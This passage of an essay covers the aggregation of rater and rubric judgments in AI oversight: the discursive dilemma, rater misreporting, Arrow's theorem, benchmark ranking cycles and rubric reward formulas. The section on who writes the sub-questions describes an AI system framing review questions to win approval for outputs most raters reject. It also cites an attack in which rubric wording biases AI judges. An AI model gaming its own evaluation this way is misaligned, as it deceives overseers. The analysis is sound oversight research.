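If the premises also settle every other question, the dictator determines the overall verdict too. If the panel may leave questions open but must accept whatever follows from its answers, the only possible aggregation rules are oligarchies over the premises.

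A rubric with a pass mark can meet all of these conditions. Suppose an output passes if it satisfies at least three of five criteria:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Criterion 5 | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

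The output meets three criteria by majority vote, so the premise-based procedure passes it even though all three raters would fail it. Dietrich and Mongin's theorem implies that any other way of deciding the criteria separately can also produce such results, unless one rater decides everything. With a higher threshold, the panel can fail an output that all three raters would pass. If each criterion needs unanimous support, for example, this happens when each rater finds the output good enough on a different set of three criteria.

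A rubric that requires an output to meet every criterion is easier to handle. The panel can fail the output on a criterion whenever one rater does, and its overall verdict will then match the raters' overall verdicts whenever those are unanimous. This works because, if the output fails overall, passing all but one criterion implies failing the last, but failing one criterion implies nothing about the others. The drawback, as in the example of the draft to a sister, is that the developer must satisfy the strictest rater on each criterion.

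How much these limits matter depends on how much unanimity matters. Someone who accepts Mongin's argument about spurious unanimity may be willing to let the panel overrule a verdict that all its members reached for different reasons. Dietrich's 2016 paper gives another reason to preserve unanimous judgments, which is that agenda setters shouldn't be able to reverse them. To prevent this even for judgments not on the agenda, the panel must always adopt some rater's complete set of answers, though the rater can vary. If the panel must also decide each question independently, then for almost every agenda with three or more questions, the only possible rules are dictatorships.

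The exception is an agenda whose questions form a scale. A panel might ask whether an output is at least mildly harmful, whether it is at least moderately harmful, and whether it is severely harmful. Majority votes on these questions always match the middle rater's answers, and adding another level to the scale can't reverse the answers about the existing levels.

### Raters who misreport their views

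Raters can also change the result by answering dishonestly. As Baumeister, Rothe and Selker (2017) explain in *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to do this from the motive. A procedure is *manipulable* if, in at least one profile, a rater who disagrees with the panel's verdict on some proposition could change that verdict to match their own by misreporting. A procedure is *strategy-proof* for a given kind of preference if raters with such preferences can never get a result they like better by misreporting.

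Dietrich and List prove that a procedure that works for every profile is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. A procedure is *monotonic* if extra support for a proposition never turns the panel against it. Under such a procedure, a false answer about accuracy affects only the verdict on accuracy, and can only push that verdict away from the rater's own view. The same two conditions make a procedure strategy-proof for raters who want the panel's verdicts to be close to their own. Such a rater prefers one result to another if it matches their views on every proposition where the other does, and on at least one more.

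The conclusion-based procedure meets both conditions because it counts only overall verdicts. Under the premise-based procedure, rater B can change the overall verdict by lying about accuracy. B thinks the advice is accurate but pushy and wants the panel to reject it. The panel accepts the advice if B answers honestly, but if B calls it inaccurate, accuracy fails by two votes to one and the panel rejects it. Rater C can get the same result by calling the advice pushy.

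| | Accurate? | Respects autonomy? | Premise-based verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Accept |
| B lies about accuracy | No (1–2) | Yes (2–1) | Reject |
| C lies about autonomy | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) | Reject |
| B and C both lie | No (1–2) | No (1–2) | Reject |

B's lie is worthwhile if B is *outcome-oriented*, meaning that B cares only about the overall verdict. A *reason-oriented* rater cares only about the panel's findings on the premises. If B is reason-oriented, B has no reason to lie, because the lie makes the panel record that the advice is inaccurate but respectful, the reverse of what B believes. The premise-based procedure is therefore strategy-proof for reason-oriented raters but not for outcome-oriented ones.

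If every rater is outcome-oriented, the two procedures lead to the same verdict. Suppose an output must meet every criterion. However the others vote, a rater can never do better than to answer yes on every criterion if they want the output to pass, and no on every criterion if they want it to fail. Each criterion then gets as many yes votes as the output as a whole would, so the premise-based procedure counts the same overall verdicts once per criterion. In the care-home case, A answers yes on both criteria, B and C answer no on both, and the advice fails both.

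This removes the accuracy advantage that the premise-based procedure has with honest raters. For example, with three raters who are each right 70% of the time on each sub-question, it now accepts 49% of good outputs instead of 61%. The developer also gets misleading feedback, because B and C together report two faults although no majority of the panel sees either one.

When meeting one criterion is enough, a single false yes can decide the result. Baumeister and colleagues imagine four judges hiring a colleague who needs expertise in at least one of four areas. More than two-thirds of the judges must agree on that area. Two judges think the candidate has expertise in drug offences. A third thinks she has no expertise in any area but wants to hire her anyway, so he claims to see expertise in drug offences too, and she gets the job.

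Computational difficulty offers some protection in theory. Ulle Endriss and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to determine whether a rater can bring the premise-based result closer to their own views overall by lying, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. But the result covers complicated agendas and raters who care about every proposition. A rater who only wants an output to fail an "all criteria" rubric can mark it down on every criterion.

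An overseer can catch some lies by checking answers against evidence. If B calls a correct cost figure wrong, the overseer can look up the figure. It is much harder to show that C is lying about finding the advice pushy, so dishonest raters can disguise an objection more safely on value-laden tasks. A panel might vote separately on the sub-questions, the connecting rule and the overall verdict to remove the opportunity to lie, but Dietrich and List prove that only a dictatorship is then non-manipulable, if the panel must give complete and consistent answers for every profile and each proposition must be able to pass or fail.

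### Who writes the sub-questions

Whoever writes a rubric can change a panel's verdict without persuading any rater or writing anything false. An AI system that proposes how reviewers should check its own work has the same power. For example, a system that predicts the care-home pattern of views could propose separate questions about accuracy and autonomy, and so get approval for advice that most of the panel rejects. If its training rewards approval, the system may learn to propose whichever questions tend to produce it, even without planning to.

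In the earlier examples, raters answer differently only because the questions mean different things. When the raters are AI models, the author can also influence their answers through wording alone. Ding and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2026, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey of rubrics. Natural-looking edits that keep the original criteria push AI judges' preferences in a consistent direction, and training on those judgments can then pass the bias to another model.

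AI judges can also give the same verdict when the meaning of a criterion changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the conversation and response unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Some of these failures may come from faulty rewrites, because a small model wrote the reversed criteria, although the researchers checked them by hand. Stronger judges may do better. Still, an overseer can't assume that an AI judge will give logically consistent answers to two equivalent sets of questions.

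If someone other than the AI system fixes the questions before seeing its output, the system can't choose questions to suit its answer. This is practical for routine tasks, but a new or complicated task may need questions written for that particular output. In that case, the overseer could use the raters' answers to work out whether an equivalent set of questions would have changed the verdict. If reversing a question's yes and no doesn't count as a change, two sub-questions give only three equivalent pairs to compare, but three sub-questions give 840 equivalent sets. With three, the overseer would have to pick out the few sets that someone might reasonably ask.

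A simpler check is to ask each rater for an overall verdict as well. Whoever writes the sub-questions can't change honest raters' overall verdicts by dividing the question differently. In the care-home and central-bank cases, this check would show that two of the three panel members rejected what the panel was about to accept. But a panel can't use it if its members are specialists who can each judge only one part of the output.

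## Ranking outputs by several criteria with Arrow's theorem

A single overseer can run into the same kind of contradiction as a panel. Suppose a user asks an AI system whether their first novel is ready to send to publishers, and an overseer ranks three possible replies on honesty, kindness and usefulness.

| | Honesty | Kindness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
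| Worst | C | A | B |

Reply A is better than B on honesty and usefulness, B is better than C on honesty and kindness, and C is better than A on kindness and usefulness. If the overseer prefers whichever reply is better on more criteria, their preferences form a cycle, and their final choice depends on which pair they compare first. They choose C if they compare A with B and then the winner with C, but they choose A if they start with B and C.

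May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that many people's preferences contain such cycles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), experimenters had found that people who compared options two at a time often made circular choices. May explained this by suggesting that they preferred whichever option was better on more criteria, and that cycles should be expected when criteria conflict. Researchers still disagree about how common lasting cycles are, because a person who wavers between similar options can also produce a cycle by chance.

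### The theorem with criteria in place of voters

Counting criteria has a drawback, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every other way to combine rankings has one too. His theorem is about voters, but it applies equally to criteria because the mathematics doesn't depend on where the rankings come from.

Suppose n criteria each rank the same outputs, with ties allowed. Write x ≻ᵢ y if output x is better than y on criterion i, and x ≻ y if x is better overall. A method f takes the profile of rankings (R₁, …, Rₙ) and returns an overall ranking. If there are at least three outputs, no method meets all of these conditions:

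| Condition | What it means for an evaluation | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works however the outputs rank on each criterion. | f gives a result for every profile (R₁, …, Rₙ). |
| Ordering | The result runs from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never forms a cycle. | f(R₁, …, Rₙ) is complete and transitive. |
| Weak Pareto | An output that is better on every criterion is better overall. | If x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y. |
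| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall comparison of two outputs depends only on how those two compare on each criterion. | If two profiles agree about x and y on every criterion, f ranks x and y the same way in both. |
| Non-dictatorship | No criterion always overrides all the others. | There is no criterion d such that x ≻ y whenever x is better than y on d. |

Comparing two outputs by counting the criteria that favor each one fails the ordering condition, as the three replies show. Ranking outputs by honesty and using the other criteria only to break ties makes honesty a dictator in Arrow's sense.

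Ranking outputs by their average position fails independence. Suppose four replies are ranked A, B, C, D on honesty and B, A, C, D on both kindness and usefulness. With four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If B drops to last place on honesty after a closer check, A wins by 10 points to 9. The overall order of A and B has changed, even though A was already more honest than B and B is still kinder and more useful than A.

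Independence is the most disputed condition. It prevents an overseer who is comparing two replies from considering any others, even though the others can provide useful information. If many replies fall between A and B on honesty, for example, the gap between A and B is probably large. Ignoring other replies seems reasonable when nobody will use them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how little anyone has written to justify the condition.

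The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two outputs. An overseer choosing between two replies can safely pick the one that does better on more criteria. But the theorem applies again if someone later combines many such choices into one ranking or scoring rule.

### Whether a criterion can change its ranking

Philosophers have debated whether Arrow's conditions make sense for criteria, mostly by discussing how scientists choose between theories. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists can reasonably weigh accuracy, simplicity and other virtues in different ways, so no single method of choosing is right. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats each virtue as a voter that ranks the theories and argues that Arrow's conditions are reasonable here too. If they are, the theorem implies that there is no acceptable method of choosing, whereas Kuhn thought there were many.

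The main objection is to unrestricted domain. A voter who prefers one party could have preferred another, so an election needs rules that work for any set of preferences. Hurley (1985), in *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence*, considered the case in which the criteria are moral values, and argued that a value can't rank the same options differently. Morreau (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, makes a similar argument about Kuhn's example of choosing between Copernicus's astronomy and Ptolemy's. If Copernicus's theory is simpler, it is necessarily simpler, so a method of choosing between the two doesn't have to handle the case in which Ptolemy's is simpler.

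Fixed rankings rule out many profiles. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, describes a simple model of science in which two criteria, simplicity and fit to the data, rank seven theories. An unrestricted domain would contain more than two billion profiles, but at most 511 can occur in the model because the simplicity ranking never changes and there are only 511 possible sets of data.

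For AI outputs, the strength of this objection depends on the criterion. The length of a finished reply is fixed, and so is its accuracy if the facts stay the same. But an overseer often has to choose a method before checking the facts, so they must allow for different results. How kind a reply is may depend on who reads it.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts that some criteria have fixed rankings but replies that the threat remains, because versions of Arrow's theorem hold for many smaller sets of profiles. When Okasha wrote, nobody had fully settled the case in which one criterion has a fixed ranking and another can rank the options in any way. The economist John Weymark had found a partial answer for rankings without ties. Some methods meet Arrow's other conditions, but among any three options, a single criterion decides the ranking of at least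 one pair.

In one such method, an overseer judges three replies by brevity and accuracy, always putting the longest reply last and ranking the other two by accuracy. This never produces a cycle, and neither criterion is a dictator. But accuracy alone decides the order of the two shorter replies and has no effect on how either compares with the longest.

### One rubric for many outputs

An overseer usually writes a rubric once and applies it to thousands of outputs. Even if no single output could have ranked differently, different sets of outputs can together produce every possible pattern of rankings. Arrow's theorem doesn't directly cover this case, because it concerns one fixed set of options.

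In 1976 Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved "single-profile" versions of Arrow's theorem, which don't require anyone's ranking to change. They replace independence with *neutrality*, which requires a method to treat two pairs of outputs alike whenever the criteria divide over them in the same way. For example, if one reply is more honest and the other is kinder and more useful, a neutral method must give the same result whichever replies they are. Morreau adapts these results to criteria. If the outputs are varied enough that every way the criteria could rank three outputs occurs somewhere among them, any neutral method that satisfies the ordering and Pareto conditions makes one criterion a dictator.

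For the proof, we number the criteria from 1 to n and compare two outputs, x and y. If y is better on every criterion, y wins. Now suppose x is better on criterion 1 only, then on criteria 1 and 2 only, and so on. When x is better on every criterion, x must win, so there is a first criterion, d, at which y stops winning. To show that d is a dictator, we take any outputs a and c such that c is better on d. Because the outputs are varied and the method is neutral, we can assume there is an output b that is better than both on every criterion before d, worse than both on every criterion after d, and between them on d itself.

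- Output b is at least as good as a overall, because b is better on criteria 1 to d, and that is enough to stop the other output from winning.
- Output c is better than b overall, because b is better only on the criteria before d, and that is not enough.

It follows that c is better than a overall, however they compare on the other criteria.

Neutrality is the easiest of these assumptions to reject, because it prevents an overseer from considering how much better one output is than another. A reply that slightly overpraises the novel and one that falsely says a publisher has accepted it are both less honest than a frank reply. If both are also kinder and more useful, a neutral method must rank each against the frank reply in the same way. Neutrality also rules out weighting criteria differently in different kinds of task. Morreau thinks it can be scientific to weigh simplicity differently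 in ecology and physics, and an overseer might similarly weigh kindness differently in medical advice and code review. But Morreau would expect consistency within one field, and a rubric for a single kind of task is meant to provide it. For such a rubric, the most natural solution is to measure how well each output does on each criterion instead of only ranking the outputs.

### Scores that can be compared across criteria

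The economist Amartya Sen showed what kind of measurement would be enough for an acceptable method, meaning one that meets versions of Arrow's conditions rewritten for scores. As Okasha explains, such a method needs some way of comparing amounts of one criterion with amounts of another.

| What the scores on each criterion show | What an overseer can compare across criteria | Is there an acceptable method? |
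|---|---|---|
| Only the order of the outputs | Nothing | No |
| How large the differences are | Nothing | No |
| How large the differences are | Levels and differences | Yes |
| Ratios, such as "twice as good" | Percentage changes | Yes, if no score can be negative |
| Meaningful absolute numbers | The numbers themselves | Yes |

If A is far more honest than B, but B is slightly kinder than A, the overseer needs a way to compare the two differences. This requires an exchange rate between them, meaning how much kindness would make up for a given loss of honesty. Rating both criteria from 1 to 10 still requires an exchange rate. If the overseer adds the two ratings, one point of kindness makes up for one point of honesty, which is a value judgment someone has made, perhaps without noticing.

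Comparing percentage changes across criteria assumes less than adding up scores. Suppose one reply answers eight of a user's questions and cites two sources, while another answers five questions and cites four sources. The first reply wins on total score, 10 to 9, but if each source counts double, the second wins 13 to 12. If the two numbers are multiplied instead, the second reply wins either way, by 20 to 16 or, with sources counted double, by 40 to 32.

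Multiplication still sets an exchange rate, because doubling the number of sources raises the score exactly as much as doubling the number of answers. An overseer who cares more about answers could square the number of answers before multiplying, and the first reply would then win by 128 to 100.

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objects that this solution is rarely available. We can measure a statistical model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but biologists in the 1940s could not have used such a count to decide whether genes were made of protein or DNA. For other virtues, such as fruitfulness, we may only ever be able to rank theories. Stegenga argues that virtues must share a scale before anyone can compare them, and that in most of science they don't.

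Okasha replies that a shared scale isn't necessary. If each criterion has its own scale with a natural zero, percentage gains on one can be compared with percentage losses on another. This comparison is enough for an acceptable method if no score can be negative. But Okasha agrees that many choices don't allow even such comparisons, and sees little real disagreement with Stegenga on that point.

Stegenga's doubts seem well founded for value-laden criteria. An overseer can count sources, but it is hard to say what zero kindness would be or what would make one reply twice as respectful as another. The overseer can still assign numbers to these qualities, but those numbers partly reflect the overseer's own view of how much each difference matters.

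Okasha and Stegenga also disagree about Bayesian ranking. A Bayesian ranks theories by multiplying two probabilities: how plausible each theory was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the theory were true. Okasha offers this as an example of an acceptable method, because probabilities carry more information than rankings. Stegenga responds that someone would first have to turn simplicity, scope and the other virtues into probabilities, and that Arrow's theorem applies to that step too. Okasha answers that the example was only meant to show how richer information helps. Stegenga's objection still matters for oversight, because a judge asked for the probability that an output is acceptable has to combine honesty, kindness and usefulness to produce that number.

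Comparable scores also allow many methods to meet Arrow's conditions, so the conditions don't select one. Okasha points out that this brings back Kuhn's problem. Two overseers could agree on every score for three replies, use methods that both meet the conditions, and still choose different replies because they trade honesty against kindness at different rates.

An overseer who believes that no amount of kindness makes up for dishonesty could rank replies by honesty and use kindness only to break ties. Okasha discusses a similar rule for scientific theories, which puts fit to the data first, and finds two problems with it. The rule needs a complete order of priority among the remaining criteria, and it works badly when the measurements contain errors. If an honesty score varies slightly at random, exact ties will be rare, and meaningless differences in the score will decide almost every comparison.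 The overseer could instead set a minimum level of honesty and rank the replies that meet it by other criteria, but someone would have to choose the minimum.

### Grades on a common scale

Grades such as "good" and "poor" require less than numerical scores, because nobody has to say how far apart they are. In *median grading*, an output is graded on each criterion, and its overall grade is the middle one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with an odd number of graders this meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. It never produces a cycle, because every output gets an overall grade from the same ordered list. Adding another output can't reverse the order of two others, provided their grades stay the same. In practice, a rater might grade a reply more harshly after seeing a better one, which could change the order.

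The method works only if the grades mean the same thing wherever they appear. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a more elaborate version of median grading, require human graders to share a "common language" of grades. When criteria take the place of people, "good" on kindness must be comparable with "good" on honesty. The table grades the three replies about the novel on a scale of bad, poor, fair, good and excellent, using two different standards for kindness. The rankings on each criterion are the same as before.

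| | Honesty | Usefulness | Kindness (strict standard) | Overall grade | Kindness (lenient standard) | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | Excellent | Fair | Bad | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Reply B | Poor | Bad | Fair | Poor | Excellent | Poor |
| Reply C | Bad | Excellent | Poor | Poor | Good | Good |

Under the strict standard, reply A wins. The lenient standard raises every kindness grade by two steps, and reply C wins, although the replies and their order on each criterion are the same. Choosing how kind a reply must be to count as "good" therefore also affects how much kindness matters compared with honesty. If different standards are equally legitimate, the grades contain no more information than the rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's again applies.

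Reply C would still win if its honesty grade were the lowest possible. With three criteria, the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst grade is, so two good grades can compensate for any failure on the third. An overseer who finds that unacceptable could rank outputs by their lowest grade instead, but that reflects a different judgment about which failures are tolerable.

### Rankings that fit along a line

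An overseer who has only rankings can still combine them by majority if they fit a suitable pattern, such as a *single-peaked* profile. In such a profile, the outputs can be arranged in a line so that, for each criterion, they get steadily worse in either direction from a single best point. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority comparisons of a single-peaked profile never form a cycle when the number of voters is odd, and the same holds when criteria take the place of voters.

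Suppose the replies about the novel run from blunt to balanced to gentle. The blunt reply is the most honest, the gentle one is the kindest, and the balanced one is second on both criteria. The balanced reply is the most useful, followed by the blunt one. The balanced reply then beats each of the others on two of the three criteria, and the blunt reply also beats the gentle one on two.

The replies in the original cycle can't be arranged in such a line. The middle reply couldn't be the worst on any criterion, but A, B and C are each the worst on one.

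Counting criteria involves a value judgment even when it produces a consistent ranking. Each criterion gets one vote, however important it is and however large the difference between the outputs. The result therefore depends on how finely the overseer divides the criteria. If a rubric splits kindness into warmth, tact and encouragement, and the replies have the same order on all three, the gentle reply beats the balanced one by three criteria to two. Stegenga points out that there is a principled way to determine who votes in an election, but not which criteria belong on a list. An overseer who splits a vague criterion to make it easier to judge should check whether the split also gives it more votes.

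### Cycles and reversals in language-model benchmarks

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined how often these problems occur when benchmarks rank language models on several metrics. Their main data come from HELM's version of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. HELM is an evaluation project that records how long a model takes and how long its answers are, as well as how many answers are correct. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores say little about current systems, but they show how real measurements can produce a cycle. These are the results for three models on formal logic:

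| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy is better, and so are shorter times and answers. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The last result shows how much information we lose by counting metrics. GPT-3.5 wins because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are a fraction of a byte shorter, but its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower, which few people who wanted correct answers would accept.

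Gordienko and colleagues searched many combinations of three models and three metrics, and found at least one combination that produced a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This shows that cycles are easy to find, but it doesn't show that a typical comparison contains one.

Ranking models by their average position avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models, ranked them by their average position on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of some of the original 15. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. It therefore pushed Claude 3 Opus,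 but not GPT-3.5, down a place on speed.

Gordienko and colleagues tested how often rankings fit along a line by combining 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, which gave 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of these (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. The number depends somewhat on how ties are broken. Reversing the alphabetical tie-breaking rule lowered it to 1,342, and random tie-breaking gave about 30% on average.

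Most of the difference between settings comes from the choice of metrics. Four of the six metrics checked in slightly different ways whether an answer was correct, and the other two measured time and length. The rankings were single-peaked throughout in 411 of the 415 settings that used only accuracy metrics, but in only 1,015 of the 3,071 that included time or length. The next table covers settings with exactly three metrics and counts each subject separately.

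| Metrics used | Rankings are single-peaked | Majority comparisons form no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for time or length | 82% | 99.9% |
| One for accuracy, plus time and length | 40% | 81% |

The middle row has almost no cycles, largely because two nearly identical accuracy metrics can outvote time or length in almost every comparison, so the third metric has little effect on the ranking. The bottom row is a better guide to what happens when criteria measure different things, but even there, time and length are quantities that a computer can measure exactly. Gordienko and colleagues didn't test criteria such as honesty or respect for autonomy, so their figures don't show how often those would conflict.

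Earlier work had focused on the problem more than on ways to avoid it. In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks made up of many tasks, with the tasks as voters. They found a trade-off between diversity and stability, in which the more the tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more sensitive the overall ranking was to irrelevant changes. Gordienko and colleagues instead look for conditions under which a consistent ranking is possible, but their results similarly suggest that one is easiest to get when the extra criteria add little new information. Rankings were more likely to be single-peaked when the metrics agreed more closely, and less likely when time or length was included.

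When the rankings don't fit along a line, Gordienko and colleagues suggest first checking whether the majority comparisons still form a consistent ranking and, if not, whether one model beats every other. If neither is true, the evaluator can take the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group, and choose among them according to the application's priorities. The researchers tried this on a separate benchmark of 80 datasets, which compared simpler machine-learning methods on accuracy, training time and running time. Majority comparisons gave a complete ranking in 40 datasets, a single winner in another 21, and a smaller group to choose from in 18 of the remaining 19. In the formal logic example, this group includes all three models. An overseer who puts accuracy first would choose GPT-4, one who puts speed first would choose Qwen1.5, and one who wants the shortest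 answers would choose GPT-3.5.

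## Turning criterion scores into one reward for training

A benchmark's publisher can name three winners and let users choose among them, but training requires a single reward for each response. Much recent work on rubrics trains models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a judge gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. The rule for combining criterion scores therefore affects both how the current responses compare and what the model will write later.

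### The weighted sum

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this formula for a prompt x and a response y:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

As before, c₁ is the verdict on the first criterion (1 or 0) and w₁ is its weight. The weights no longer have to sum to 1, because dividing by their total keeps the rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. This is *explicit aggregation* because a formula combines the verdicts.

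One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard calculation gives 780 units, but correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous, and the reference answer recommends about 150. In training, essential criteria are weighted 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and common pitfalls 0.8. Suppose one response warns about overcorrection but still recommends the full 780 units, while another briefly recommends the safe dose and explains why.

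| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Safe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation before adjusting the dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
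| Reward | | 2.8 / 5.2 = 54% | 2.5 / 5.2 = 48% |

The dangerous answer gets the higher reward because its correct use of the formula and the patient's data makes up for the wrong dose. Giving the dose a larger weight would fix this case, but a response could still make up for a wrong dose if the rubric had enough other criteria.

### Groups, vetoes and overall ratings

An overseer can limit compensation by putting criteria into groups that earn credit only as a whole. If W₁ is the total weight of the first group, and g₁ is 1 when the response meets every criterion in that group and 0 otherwise, the reward for G groups is

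R = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + W_G g_G) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_G)

Suppose the bicarbonate rubric puts the safe dose, its explanation and the warning in one group and the remaining criteria in another. The safe answer still gets 48%, but the full-dose answer gets 0% because it fails at least one criterion in each group.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives each group a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. A negative weight is weaker, because a response can earn back the lost points elsewhere. The reward still sums the group scores, so a good result in one group can make up for a failure in another. An overseer who finds that unacceptable would need a failure clause that cancels the whole reward.

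With *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the response and the entire rubric and gives one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues ask for a rating from 1 to 10 and rescale it to between 0 and 1. They instruct the judge to consider all the criteria together, but not how to weigh them against each other.

### One judge is not a panel

Explicit aggregation resembles the premise-based procedure, because a fixed rule combines separate answers into a result. Implicit aggregation is closer to the conclusion-based procedure, because the judge's views on the criteria affect the reward only through the overall rating.

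The discursive dilemma requires different majorities for different claims, so it can't arise with a single judge. If the judge applied the rubric's weights exactly and assessed each criterion the same way both times, explicit and implicit aggregation would give the same reward, apart from rounding. When the rewards differ, the judge either combined the criteria differently or assessed some of them differently when reading them together.

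The accuracy advantage of the premise-based procedure doesn't carry over either, because when there is only one judge, no others can outvote its mistakes. If the judge wrongly decides that a response recommends the safe dose, the mistake enters the sum with the criterion's full weight.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combines the two approaches by grouping criteria. Its formula multiplies separate verdicts within each group, but in practice the judge reads a description of the group and returns a single yes or no. The judge therefore combines the criteria within each group, and a weighted sum combines the groups.

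### When the order of pooling matters

With several raters, an overseer can combine the criteria for each rater first or pool the raters on each criterion first. Suppose there are n raters. Rater i gives criterion k the score sᵢₖ and the weight wᵢₖ, and each rater's weights sum to 1. If the raters work out their own overall scores and the panel averages them, the result is

A = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ sᵢₖ

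If the panel instead averages the weights and the scores on each criterion, writing w̄ₖ and s̄ₖ for these averages, the result is

B = Σₖ w̄ₖ s̄ₖ

Subtracting one from the other, criterion by criterion, gives

A − B = Σₖ [(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢₖ sᵢₖ − w̄ₖ s̄ₖ] = Σₖ Cov(wₖ, sₖ)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance between weight and score on criterion k. It is positive if the raters who care most about the criterion tend to give the output higher scores on it, and negative if they tend to give lower ones. If all raters use the same weights or agree on every score, every covariance is zero and the order doesn't matter.

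Here are two raters who disagree about both:

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on autonomy | Accuracy score | Autonomy score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rater 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The average overall score is 0.8, but multiplying each criterion's average weight by its average score and adding the results gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The difference of 0.3 is the sum of the covariances between weight and score, which are 0.15 for each criterion. Each rater thinks the output does well on the criterion that rater considers most important, and averaging weights and scores separately loses that information.

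If the raters swap scores but keep their weights, each gives the output only 0.2 overall. The average score on each criterion doesn't change, so the second calculation still gives 0.5. Real raters could easily score this way, since someone who cares a great deal about accuracy may also judge it most strictly. An overseer who collects scores on each criterion and applies one set of weights would then overestimate how acceptable the raters find the output. Using one set of weights is a mistake only if the raters' own priorities should count, and they shouldn't when the raters are applying a published policy.

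Shared weights are not enough to make the order irrelevant if the rule contains an "and". In the care-home example, rater A says yes to both accuracy and autonomy, B only to accuracy and C only to autonomy. If the advice earns credit only by meeting both criteria, the reward can take four values:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Take a majority vote on each criterion, then apply "and" | 1 |
| Average the answers on each criterion, then multiply | 0.44 |
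| Apply "and" to each rater's answers, then average | 0.33 |
| Apply "and" to each rater's answers, then take a majority vote | 0 |

The two majority votes reproduce the discursive dilemma. Averaging reduces the conflict but leaves a gap of 0.11, which comes from another covariance, the one between the raters' answers on the two criteria.

Thresholds have a similar effect. Many rubrics subtract points for errors, and the training reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* replaces any negative total with zero. If two raters' totals are −0.4 and 0.6, averaging them before applying this rule gives 0.1, but applying the rule to each total before averaging gives 0.3.

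### Explicit and implicit rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal and colleagues compared the two kinds of aggregation by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Larger models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. The model being trained wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

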